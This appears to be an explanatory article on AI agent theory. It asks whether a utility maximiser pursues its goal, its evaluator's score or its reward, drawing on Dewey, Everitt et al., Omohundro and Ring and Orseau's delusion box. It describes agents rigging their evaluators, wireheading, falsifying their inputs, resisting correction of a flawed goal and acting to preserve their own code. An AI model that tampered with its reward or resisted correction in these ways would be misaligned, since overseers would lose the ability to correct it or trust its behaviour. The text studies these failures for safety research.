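# What governs a utility-maximising agent: its goal, the component that evaluates the goal, or the reward signal?

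## Which parts of an agent could govern what it does?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. A utility-maximising agent has a rule for how good each possible result would be, and it takes the action it expects to come out best by that rule. Besides its goal, such an agent often has a mechanism that computes how well it is meeting the goal. If people trained it by reward, there is also a stream of numbers that marked its results as better or worse. Usually the goal, the mechanism and the reward all favour the same action. When they don't, researchers disagree about whether the agent pursues its goal, a high output from the mechanism, or the reward.

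### The loop and its parts

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, and acts. The action changes something in the environment, which then produces the next observation. The agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy maps what it has observed to what it does next. A policy might be a lookup table, a neural network, or a slow calculation that runs again at every step, because the term refers only to which action follows which observations.

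A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome or history a number for how good it is by the agent's goal. Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent also needs a world model, its means of predicting what each action would lead to and with what probability. It can then compare actions by their expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all possible outcomes o

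Here a is an action, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. The formula multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. An even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth nothing comes to 5, so the agent would prefer a certain outcome worth 6. U can measure anything, including a count of diamonds or the number on a dial.

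A goal can also be a cruder pass-or-fail test, such as "is there a diamond in the tray?" Such a test cannot rank two plans that are both certain to pass, and when results are uncertain, an agent can only use it to pick the plan most likely to pass. A utility function can assign different values to different outcomes, so an agent whose utility rises with the number of diamonds prefers ten to nine and can weigh a small chance of a hundred against a certain nine.

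A reward signal is a number that the agent receives at each step from its environment or its trainers. The rule or program that produces it, called the reward function, may lie wholly outside the agent. An agent can apply a utility function to a future it has only predicted, but it can only guess at a reward it has not yet received. Designers usually want a reward-trained agent to do well over the long run, so they add up its rewards and give later ones less weight: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A value function estimates the total future reward or utility to expect from a situation or action. For example, a chess program one move from delivering checkmate may have received no reward yet, but its position has a high value.

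An agent also needs an evaluator, the physical or software component that computes how well a goal is met (some authors call it a grader). It can sit inside the agent and score plans before the agent acts, or sit outside and score results afterwards. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, uses the term "motivation system" for the inner kind, meaning whatever mechanisms work out how far a considered action, or even a line of thought, advances the agent's goals. The evaluator is distinct from the utility function, though the two are easy to confuse because they agree when all goes well. The utility function is a rule, like the rules of addition, while the evaluator is an object, like a pocket calculator, and can break or be tampered with.

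### A robot that makes diamonds

Suppose engineers build a robot to make diamonds and install a counter that records each one. The goal is diamonds, and the counter is an evaluator. During training, the engineers pass the counter's reading to the robot as the reward signal. The robot can now either run the diamond press ("Make") or rewire the counter ("Rig").

| Action | Diamonds | Counter reading |
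|---|---|---|
| Make | 10 | 10 |
| Rig | 0 | 100 |

If U counts diamonds, "make" scores 10 and "rig" scores 0, so the robot makes diamonds. If U is the counter reading, "make" scores 10 and "rig" scores 100, so the robot rewires the counter. The world model and the formula are the same in both cases. The robot that rewires the counter correctly predicts that there will be no diamonds, but that prediction does not affect the scores.

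The result is much the same if the rewiring might fail. Suppose it works with probability p and otherwise leaves the reading at zero. The expected reading from "rig" is then 100p, so a robot that maximises the reading will rig as soon as p exceeds one in ten. The expected number of diamonds from "rig" is zero whatever p is. Getting better at electronics therefore makes only the robot that maximises readings more likely to rig its counter. Before rigging was possible, the two robots would have behaved identically, so nobody could have told by watching which one the engineers had built.

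The example assumes that everyone, including the robot, agrees on what a diamond is, which is a real simplification. Herd and colleagues discuss a diamond-maximising agent because even a goal as plain as "carbon atoms with four neighbours" might come to mean something else to an agent that later learns about quarks.

How a robot would come to choose "rig" depends on whether it predicts the results of its actions. A model-free agent acts from learned tendencies, without predicting results. Tomasik (2014) gives the example of a crayfish that learns to avoid the part of its tank where it tends to get shocked, without needing to know why the shocks come. A model-free robot that had never touched the counter's wiring would have no particular tendency to touch it, and would have to rig the counter by chance before the high reading could strengthen the habit. A model-based agent predicts the results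 of its actions and chooses among them, so it could work out that rigging the counter would produce a high reading without having tried it.

Herd and colleagues point out, though, that prediction takes vastly more computation than learned tendencies do, and that people seem to rely on it for only some of their decisions. They suggest that an artificial agent might steer its thoughts by learned tendencies and use full prediction only for its actions, so a real system may well use both.

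Agents can use a world model for different purposes. Herd and colleagues treat an agent that pursues a goal in the world as highly similar to a model-based learner. Tomasik distinguishes the two, and his distinction matters for the diamond robot. A model-based learner in the usual sense builds its model to collect reward more efficiently, so a good model of the counter's wiring makes rigging the counter attractive to it. An agent that chooses whatever it predicts will bring it the most reward is a reward maximiser. Daniel Dewey uses the term "observation-utility maximiser" for an agent that instead scores predicted histories with its own utility function.

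Training is also distinct from acting. Reinforcement learning, the standard family of methods for training agents by reward, adjusts the policy so that actions which led to reward become more likely in similar circumstances. Acting means using the policy as it currently is. Some agents keep learning while they act, while others use a policy that engineers have frozen. With a frozen policy, the robot would still do something when switched on, even if the engineers had removed the counter.

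### Three senses of "govern"

Someone who asks what governs this robot could mean at least three things. They could be asking which quantity the robot's choice rule picks actions to increase, which computation physically produces the choice, or what in training made the robot choose this way.

The question of what governs an agent can have three answers that are all true of the same agent. Suppose engineers trained a robot using a counter's readings as the reward signal, and the robot now picks whichever action it predicts will yield the most diamonds. Its goal is diamonds. A calculation in its hardware causes each choice, so damaging the part that performs the calculation changes the choices. The counter's readings shaped the robot during training.

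Much of the disagreement about utility maximisers comes from switching between these meanings. The claim that an agent only ever maximises the output of its evaluator can be right as a statement about causes, since the agent carries out the plan with the highest score. But the agent would tamper with its evaluator to get higher scores only if it aimed at high scores. It would have to predict what the evaluator will put out after the tampering, and pick actions to raise that number. The robot in the last paragraph uses its circuit to score predicted diamonds, and a plan to rewire the circuit contains no predicted diamonds.

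Similarly, the fact that trainers rewarded an agent doesn't show that the agent pursues reward. It may do so, depending on what the training did to its policy.

An agent's evaluator matters even when the agent aims at diamonds and has no interest in high scores as such. If the circuit that scores a robot's plans mistakes glass for diamond, the robot will make glass. Concluding from the agent's goal that its evaluator hardly matters is as mistaken as the opposite inference, though rarer.

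### Wireheading and the rats

Wireheading usually means raising one's own reward or score without achieving the goal it was meant to track. Herd and colleagues trace the word to a 1969 science-fiction story by Larry Niven, where it refers to running an electric current into the brain's pleasure centres. Writers on AI have since broadened the term in different ways. Tomasik uses it to mean faking reward signals. Herd and colleagues apply it to any change to an agent's reward system that subverts the system's original function, and they also include cases where an agent keeps its goals but alters its picture of the world until they seem fulfilled. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, list wireheading separately from misspecified reward functions, where the fault lies in what the designers chose to reward.

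Niven's story draws on experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner carried out at McGill University in the 1950s. According to *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), the discovery was an accident that began when Olds tried to place an electrode in a rat's mid-brain and missed. He then gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and it kept going back. He could steer it to almost any spot by rewarding each step with a small shock. In another test, he withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and the current available halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to the halfway point, where it stopped every time without going on to the food.

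Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, moved rats to a box where they could press a lever to stimulate their own brains with an electric current. On each of two days, the lever worked for three hours and did nothing for half an hour, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. If a rat pressed more while the lever worked, stimulation at the electrode's location acted as a reward. Olds and Milner described the resulting control over the rat's behaviour as "extreme" when the electrode was in the septal area, near the middle of the brain.

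Later measurements bear this out, with qualifications that retellings tend to omit. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that a rat with no current pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, more or less by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, rates started at around 200 an hour and reached 7,000 for the most effective sites. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and tolerated far more painful shocks to the feet than hungry rats would for food. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. In Niven's stories the rats press until they die, but stimulating the septal area, where this research began, could satiate a rat. One that pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day pressed only about 1,000 times in 24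 hours when it had the pedal all day.

To test whether pressing the pedal was a compulsion peculiar to a small box, Olds ran rats through a maze. They took over 100 seconds on average to reach the pedal on the first run of the first day, and 12 seconds on the first run of the fourth day, without any stimulation beforehand. That is good evidence against a compulsion that each shock triggers anew. But it doesn't show whether the rats predicted the current and aimed for it or had only learned a strong tendency to turn left and then right, because either would make them quick on the fourth day.

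It is also unclear whether the rats enjoyed themselves. Olds took the pressing as a sign of pleasure, but according to *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*, later researchers interpreted such behaviour as "wanting", which need not involve "liking". *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* attributes the same change of view to experiments that measured liking separately, through animals' reactions to tastes.

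The comparison with artificial agents is closest when the agent has a reward signal to raise. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) matches the rat's press with the agent's action and the current with its reward, and notes that an agent without a reward signal has nothing that corresponds precisely to the wire. A diamond robot that maximises its counter reading is in the rat's position, but one that maximises diamonds would gain nothing by rewiring the counter.

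An experiment on rats comes closer to separating what shapes an animal from what it works for. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) used light to fire the dopamine neurons that are active when something unexpected happens and there is something to learn. The neurons were fired either 20 times a second, close to the natural rate, or 50 times a second, well above it.

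Rats normally learn nothing about a sound that accompanies a light if the light already predicts food. When Millard and colleagues added stimulation at the lower rate as the food arrived, the rats learned to connect the sound with the food too. Yet rats would hardly work for the same stimulation. They pressed a lever for it when one press was enough, but their effort dropped off when it took an average of five presses and then ten, though they kept working for sugar pellets at those same requirements. Rats that received the faster stimulation kept working for it. The groups were small (six rats and five in the lever experiment, nine in the learning one), and the learning effect only just passed the usual threshold for significance. If the effect holds up, a signal can be effective at changing what an animal does even when the animal makes little effort to get it.

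## Does a utility maximiser pursue its goal or a high score from its evaluator?

Researchers have to infer what a rat is working for from how hard it presses, but they can determine what a formal agent pursues from its choice rule, provided they check where the score comes from. In 2011 Daniel Dewey compared two choice rules that are written almost identically but lead agents to behave differently as soon as the agents can interfere with their own scoring.

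### Dewey's two choice rules

Dewey built on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it, AIXI sends out an action at each step and gets back an observation and a reward. It gives a probability to every computable environment that it might be in, and it chooses actions that lead to a high expected reward. No physical computer could run it, but it is the purest case of a reward maximiser. If h stands for a complete history of actions, observations and rewards up to some final step m, the rule is:

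Reward maximiser: choose the action a that maximises Σ P(h | a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

The sum runs over all possible histories, and r₁ to rₘ are the rewards that occur in h. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser has a different last factor:

Observation-utility maximiser: choose the action a that maximises Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

Under the reward rule, the agent predicts the numbers that something else will send it and adds them up, while under Dewey's alternative it predicts a history and evaluates that history itself. The diamond robot therefore rigs its counter under the reward rule, but makes diamonds under Dewey's alternative if U is the number of stones in its tray.

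U evaluates the whole history, so it can distinguish between histories that produce the same reward. Suppose the robot could also repair a larger press and make 100 diamonds with it. The counter would then read 100, as it does after rigging. The reward maximiser would be indifferent between repairing and rigging, and would choose rigging if the repair had a slight chance of failing. U assigns 100 to the history with the repair and 0 to the one with the rigging. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider this the main advantage of utility functions over rewards. A goal that can refer to the agent's own actions can assign a lower value to a history in which the agent manipulated the signal.

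The drawback is that, while a person can hand out rewards case by case, someone has to write U down before the agent starts. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, calls this a strictly harder problem but also a strictly safer approach. An AIXI rewarded whenever a man called Bob pushes a button might help Bob, but it might also threaten or deceive him, or get someone else to replace him.

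A reward maximiser is a utility maximiser whose U(h) is the sum of the rewards in h, so saying that an agent maximises utility doesn't settle whether it pursues its goal or a high score from its evaluator. Dewey argued that the reverse reduction fails. An observation-utility maximiser can't be turned into a reward maximiser just by defining a final reward equal to U(h), because a reward in this framework is part of what the agent observes and comes from the environment. An engineer could build a device that computes U(h) and sends the result to the agent, but the agent would then gain by rigging the device.

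Dewey also took it as true by definition that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. Alex Turner disputes this, but the contrast between the two rules doesn't depend on who is right.

### Using a function and mentioning it

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, reads Dewey's contrast as the difference between using a function and mentioning it. Philosophers draw the same distinction for words. The sentence "Paris lies on the Seine" uses the name to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name itself. An observation-utility maximiser uses U by applying it to a predicted future to get a score. A reward maximiser mentions its evaluator, treating it as one more object in the world and predicting its future output.

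The same utility function can serve as an agent's goal or as the evaluator whose score the agent tries to raise. Suppose a robot has a correctly written diamond-counting function in its memory, but its choice rule ranks actions by the number that the function's circuit will show tomorrow. An engineer who found the function in memory might conclude that the robot's goal is diamonds, yet the robot would rewire the circuit to show a higher number as soon as it could. To identify the robot's goal, the engineer also has to check where the function appears in the choice rule.

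### The objection that a utility function has to run on something

In a newsgroup thread about Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* (Tyler, 2011), Curt Welch argued that Dewey had overlooked the hardware. Any observation-utility maximiser that someone builds must contain a component that calculates the expected value. Welch therefore treated the agent as two machines, one that calculates the value and another that picks actions to maximise the first one's output. Calling the calculating part "agent" or "environment" makes no difference, he argued, because a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it could modify that part. He concluded that Dewey's own argument against reward maximisers applies to every agent that anyone could build. A commenter on Heinisch's post likewise argues that the machine will wirehead if it is physically able to and can learn that doing so maximises its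 measure.

Welch is right that a physical computation causes each choice, but "maximising the output" can describe two different calculations. Suppose the diamond robot scores its plans with an internal circuit, and one plan is to rewire that circuit so that it always shows 100.

| How the robot scores a plan | Make diamonds | Rewire the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| It feeds the predicted future into the circuit as it is now | 10 | 0 |
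| It predicts what the circuit will show afterwards | 10 | 100 |

Either way, the robot needs hardware to find the highest-scoring plan, but it prefers the rewiring only if it ranks plans by the circuit's later reading. Welch's conclusion is correct for such a robot. He extends it to all robots by assuming that an agent that chooses by computation must be aiming at that computation's future results, but the need for hardware does not imply this. Dewey replied along these lines that his agent evaluates futures with its current utility function and does not try to bring about futures to which it will assign a high utility once they arrive.

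Any plan to modify the circuit must also pass evaluation by the unmodified circuit. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* shows this with a causal diagram. An agent might benefit if its current reward description were different, but its action cannot influence the description it is using to choose that action. The post also reports a test in a simulated world of rocks and diamonds. A standard reinforcement learner quickly discovered that tampering brought it more reward, while an agent that judged by its current reward function did not tamper. The standard learner collected more reward, but the other agent did much better at the task of collecting diamonds. This is a single toy environment, but both agents were running code, which is the condition under which Welch expected the difference to disappear.

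The objection is partly right. The agent's present computation causes its choice, so anything that alters the computation alters what the agent does. If a hardware fault makes the circuit count glass as diamond, the robot will make glass from then on.

Welch also doubted that any practical machine would consider possible futures before each move. He expected machines to learn which choices had worked in similar circumstances and repeat them, predicting only the reward. Dewey's formulas don't describe such a machine, and what it would do about its own circuits depends on the habits it learned in training. Tyler answered that predicting a reward usually requires predicting the circumstances that will bring it.

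Tyler's view lay between Dewey's and Welch's. He pointed out that designers can wire in the goal if the evaluator is inside the agent, whereas an agent with an outside evaluator has to infer the goal from its rewards. But he thought systems like Dewey's would probably wirehead unless designers took special care. Welch conceded that an engineer might entangle the evaluator so thoroughly with the rest of the machine that the machine would break itself before it could benefit from a false reading.

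### Fake utility

Some of Dewey's critics thought he had focused on the wrong danger. An agent that leaves its evaluator alone can still pursue results that only look like the real thing. A commenter on Heinisch's post asks how anyone could teach a machine to tell real utility from apparent utility when it has only sensory data. Dewey's U applies to histories of what the agent observes and does. If U counts diamond-shaped patches in the camera image, a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens satisfies it as well as a tray full of real diamonds would.

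This is a serious problem, but it differs from Welch's. The robot with the photograph is doing what its utility function, U, ranks highest, and its evaluator is computing U correctly. The fault is in U itself, which scores images when the designers meant it to score stones. Since U can also depend on actions, the designers could make it assign zero to any history in which the robot puts something in front of its own lens. That works only for tricks that the designers foresee or that U can somehow detect. The extreme case of such a trick is the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

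### Which part of the agent does the maximising?

The formulas represent an agent as a single thing with one choice rule, but engineers would build it out of parts. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, worries about what would happen if one part improved much faster than the others. He imagines an agent with five modules. One interprets the evidence, one suggests plans, one predicts where each plan would lead, one assigns values to the predictions, and one makes the final decision.

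A module might break down when it gets more computing power. Suppose the prediction module contains a rough model of what a human being is. With vastly more computation to search with, it might mistake rocks and waterfalls for humans and predict that they will answer questions. A breakdown like this in most modules would leave the agent useless and fairly harmless, but if the valuing module broke down, an otherwise competent agent would pursue a nearly random goal.

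Armstrong sees a more serious problem if a module becomes very good at its own task, as though it were an agent itself. The decision module's task is to pick the plan that the valuing module rates highest. If it became skilled at predicting those ratings, it might start choosing plans that inflate later ratings or get the valuing module rewired. The robot would then behave like a reward maximiser, even though it began with a valuing module that counted diamonds.

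One reader of Armstrong's argument asked why anybody would train the decision module to optimise for future ratings. If its task is to make the current decision well, improving it makes it find the highest-rated plan more reliably. This holds even when the search is difficult, because getting better at finding that plan doesn't make the module optimise for future ratings.

The reply seems right for a module whose task ends with each decision. But designers might well train the decision module to maximise the total of its ratings over a long run, as is usual in reinforcement learning. The module could then become a reward maximiser in Dewey's sense, with the valuing module as its source of reward. So whether Armstrong's worry applies depends on how engineers train the modules. *Embedded Agency* raises the general problem of subsystems that become optimisers at odds with the whole agent.

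### Why an agent would keep its goal

A diamond robot that follows Dewey's rule has a reason to keep its evaluator working, because its later choices depend on the evaluator, but it has no reason to raise the evaluator's readings. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurement systems from corruption. It calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

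Suppose someone offers to replace the robot's utility function with one that counts glass beads. The robot could make 1,000 beads a day, and the new function would give each of those days a score of 1,000. But the robot evaluates the offer with its current function, which counts diamonds. That future contains none, so the offer scores zero and the robot turns it down. The robot can do this without valuing its utility function for its own sake. A future robot that counts diamonds will make more of them, so keeping the function serves the same purpose as keeping the press oiled.

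Omohundro allows that some exceptional systems will want to modify their utility functions. Dewey mentions one kind, an agent whose utility function directly assigns value to futures in which the agent has altered itself.

Omohundro's argument assumes that when the robot evaluates the offer, it judges the future by its current utility function and foresees how it would behave with the new one. Everitt and colleagues worked out what happens to an agent that fails to do one or the other.

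### Three ways to judge a rewrite

In Everitt and colleagues' model, every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, such as a chess move. The other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step, and the agent can stay unchanged by selecting the one it already has. The agent can make any modification at any time. This deliberately overestimates what a real machine could do, so if such an agent leaves itself alone, a less capable one should too. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the step before, where γ is less than 1. The agent's total utility therefore can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

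They define three agents by the formula that each uses to value an action. Here uₜ is the utility function that the agent has now, and uₜ₊₁ is the one that it will have after the action:

Hedonistic: expected uₜ₊₁ of this step + γ × (value of the rest, scored at each step by the utility function the agent will have by then)

Ignorant: expected uₜ of this step + γ × (value of the rest, scored by uₜ, on the assumption that the present policy keeps choosing)

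Realistic: expected uₜ of this step + γ × (value of the rest, scored by uₜ, with the new policy choosing)

A hedonistic agent wants to score its situation highly at every future moment, by whatever standard it has at that moment. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present standard but overlooks that it will act differently once modified. Designers tend to get an ignorant agent when they give it a world model in which actions never affect the agent itself. A realistic agent also judges by its present standard, but it correctly predicts how its successor will behave. This is the agent Omohundro had in mind.

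Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and gets back the state of the game and a reward, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its initial utility function is the reward it receives. Then it discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, by typing a certain command instead of a move.

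To put numbers on the example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent's best play is worth 0.5 a step by the original utility function. After the rewrite every move scores 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones. Suppose it then plays carelessly, which is worth only 0.1 a step by the original function. Suppose also that the agent can make one last good move along with the rewrite, as the formal model allows.

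| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function because the new function will give every later step the maximum. The ignorant agent is indifferent. It scores the future by the original function and expects its present policy to keep playing good chess, so the rewrite seems to change nothing. The realistic agent keeps its utility function, because it expects a rewrite to yield 0.5 for the good move it makes at the same time, then 0.1 per step from a successor that no longer tries to win.

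The realistic agent is not generally averse to changing itself. If its successor's play were worth c per step, the rewrite would be worth 0.5 + 9c, which is exactly 5 when c is 0.5. So the agent may well accept new code that finds equally good moves in less computing time. Everitt and colleagues consider this an advantage over adding a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, because a penalty that didn't also discourage useful changes would be hard to write.

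### What the theorems prove

According to Theorem 14, hedonistic agents modify themselves. The proof uses a policy that sets the utility function to a constant 1 at every step. The hedonistic formula then gives this policy a value of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No step can be worth more than 1, so no other policy can do better. The agent's actions in the world don't affect this total, so a chess-playing agent could make any move, even an illegal one, and get the same value.

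Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent result holds even for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how its successors will behave. It would knowingly become a terrible chess player, because the function that gives bad chess a low score would no longer be in use. In the worst case, they suggest, such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, which could make it hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't mind being shut down.

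According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gives a course of action the same value whichever modification it includes. The proof compares two policies that make the same moves in the world and differ in a single modification. The agent predicts the future as if it will keep following its present policy, and neither its predictions nor its scores depend on past modifications, so it predicts the same future for both policies and values them equally. It therefore has no incentive to make or avoid a harmful modification, and it might damage its own circuitry by accident.

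Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every successor it actually installs will also choose optimally by the original utility function, u₁. To prove this, suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a successor that would choose suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so installing that successor would yield a lower expected u₁ than keeping the initial policy. An agent that chooses optimally will therefore not install it. The same reasoning applies to each successor's choice of its own successor.

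Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by u₁, since the realistic formula is the expected u₁-utility written out step by step. It is less obvious that the agent remains safe when it hands control to successors it has chosen, with no rule against self-modification.

Together, the theorems answer Welch more exactly than Dewey could in 2011. All three agents could run on the same hardware, with the same circuit computing the same initial function. The hedonistic agent behaves as Welch predicted because it aims at what its evaluator will report in future, while the realistic agent aims at what its present function describes. The three agents' formulas differ in which utility function scores the future and in whose choices the agent expects to determine its later actions. Extending Theorem 14 to agents with foresight shows that, of these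 two differences, the choice of utility function makes a rewrite attractive.

Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment. Other writers would also apply it to the hedonistic rewrite.

### Other models of self-modification

Hibbard (2012) had already concluded that, under some usual assumptions, agents that can modify their utility functions will not choose to. According to Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard's Proposition 4 shows only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. That is a weak guarantee, because the ignorant agent in the chess example scores 5 whether or not it ruins itself, which makes both choices optimal. Hibbard avoided the problem by assuming that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Theorem 16 does not need that assumption. It holds however a realistic agent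 breaks ties, because a rewrite that makes the agent's play worse never ties with leaving itself alone.

Heinisch compared several agents whose utility functions change over time, and tentatively favoured one that maximises the utility it will experience at each step, as measured by its utility function at that step. This is in effect the hedonistic agent, and Heinisch agreed in the discussion that it would probably wirehead if the terms were good enough. A commenter proposed an agent that uses its current function to judge outcomes but predicts that it will use a later function to make later choices, which matches the realistic agent.

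The discussion of Heinisch's post also includes a small game in which the change comes from outside. An agent sends A or B, and then A or B again. Between the two moves, a program predictably changes its payoffs:

| Moves | Original payoff | Payoff after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An ignorant agent sends A, expecting to send A again and get 10. After the change it prefers B, so it sends B and ends up with −1 by its original payoffs. A realistic agent foresees that it will send B on the second move whatever it does first, so it sends B from the start and gets 1. A hedonistic agent sends A and then B on purpose, because the new payoffs give it 10, so its moves alone don't distinguish it from the ignorant agent.

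Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring modelled self-modification much as Everitt and colleagues did, with actions that can select the agent's future program. They also devised the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent maximal utility for becoming a "simpleton" that takes the same default action for ever. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility-maximising agent would accept, but the commenter who proposed the realistic agent claims that it would refuse.

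Both answers can be right because they apply to different versions of the gambit. In Heinisch's version, the high utility comes from changing the agent's utility function, so a realistic agent sees no gain in it. In LessWrong's version, the agent would really get more of what it already values than it could otherwise obtain. For example, a realistic diamond robot would agree to be frozen in exchange for a million diamonds if it could never make that many on its own.

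Theorem 16 doesn't rule this out, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes cannot depend on how it has modified itself. In their model, nobody can give an agent something in return for changing its code. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, also considers environments that can read and write the agent's program, where such a bargain is possible. So an agent may give up its utility function, or its ability to act, when doing so serves the goal it has at the time.

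### Where the theorem stops

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows what its modifications do. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step, since a real agent would have to learn the effects of changing itself. A robot might install a patch that it believes will speed up planning but that actually damages its ability to recognise diamonds. Evaluating the patch by its current goal would not prevent this mistake, because the robot's prediction of what the patch does is wrong.

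The proof also holds only if the agent optimises perfectly. An agent that makes small planning mistakes might approve a slightly worse successor, which would be more likely to approve an even worse one.

The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent actually reaches. The theorem allows a successor to contain absurd instructions for chess positions that should never arise under its policy, because those instructions should never be used. This is harmless if the agent's model of the world is accurate, but it might not be if the agent has misjudged which positions can arise.

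A realistic agent's tendency to keep its goal is beneficial only if the goal is good, because an agent with a badly specified u₁ will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers intend u₁ to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent may have reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove any routine that makes it try unpromising actions to gain information, since such routines typically lower its expected utility.

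The theorem also doesn't apply to falsified inputs. The chess agent's original utility function is the reward it receives. Under the realistic formula, the agent would leave that function alone, but Everitt and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out the agent modifying the chess program to receive a high reward without winning. The agent would still be pursuing its original goal, because that goal is to maximise a number it receives from outside.

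## What if the agent can falsify what its evaluator sees?

An agent that protects its utility function may still tamper with the information the function takes as input. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave this problem its standard form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They worked out which kinds of agent would use a delusion box to falsify their own observations. According to *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued before then that AIXI would find ways to control the channel that delivers its reward.

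### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, where its task lies, and a delusion box, which sits between that environment and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program for the box. The inner environment responds with an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output. Initially, the program passes everything through unchanged. The box represents any means of controlling one's own inputs, from putting a photograph in front of a camera to rewiring a sensor.

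A reward maximiser receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't know at first whether there is a box. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work. Its expected reward per step is then:

Using the box: at least P × 1

Not using the box: at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

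The expression for not using the box favours honest work by counting it as earning the full reward in any world without a box. Even so, using the box is better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If honest work earns an average reward r̄ of 0.6, this threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At P = 0.75, the box earns at least 0.75 and honest work at most 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

Raising the reward for honest work only postpones the switch. An average honest reward of 0.9 raises the threshold to about 0.91, and the threshold stays below 1 as long as honest work brings less than the maximum reward. An agent that keeps exploring can become certain enough to pass it. The agent may also switch sooner, because the formula gives only the latest point at which it will switch. For example, if honest work brought 0.6 in every world and a failed attempt to use a box brought nothing, any P above 0.6 would be enough.

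Agents that don't maximise rewards can have the same problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations first pass a test, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose honest work would take five steps, while the box could display a passing sequence in two. Honest success is worth 1/32 and using the box is worth at least P × 1/4, so the agent does better with the box whenever P exceeds 1/8. Their prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to display a sequence it can predict without error, because it would keep making mistakes if it observed a complex world.

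An agent can obtain a reward, a passed test or a correct prediction by choosing its own inputs, but a knowledge-seeking agent can't gain knowledge this way. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, so it looks for observations that it could not have predicted. If it told the box to display some pattern, it would see that pattern in every world that contains a box, and would learn nothing about which of those worlds it was in.

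Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Such an agent would be little help to someone who wants diamonds, because it would make them only if doing so were informative. Ring and Orseau's case is also informal, consisting of "statements" supported by "arguments". The statement about knowledge-seeking claims only that an idealised agent that already knows its true environment will not use the delusion box consistently.

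### What a deluded agent does next

A reward maximiser only has to overwrite its reward, so it still sees everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations of the world, so they no longer see what is happening in it. This difference matters when the agent has something to lose.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the agent either keeps its program or becomes a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. A reward maximiser that has set the box to show 1 gets the full reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it does best by acting like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. It no longer needs to do its task, but it still has reason to watch for threats, and it can do so only because true information about the world still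 reaches it.

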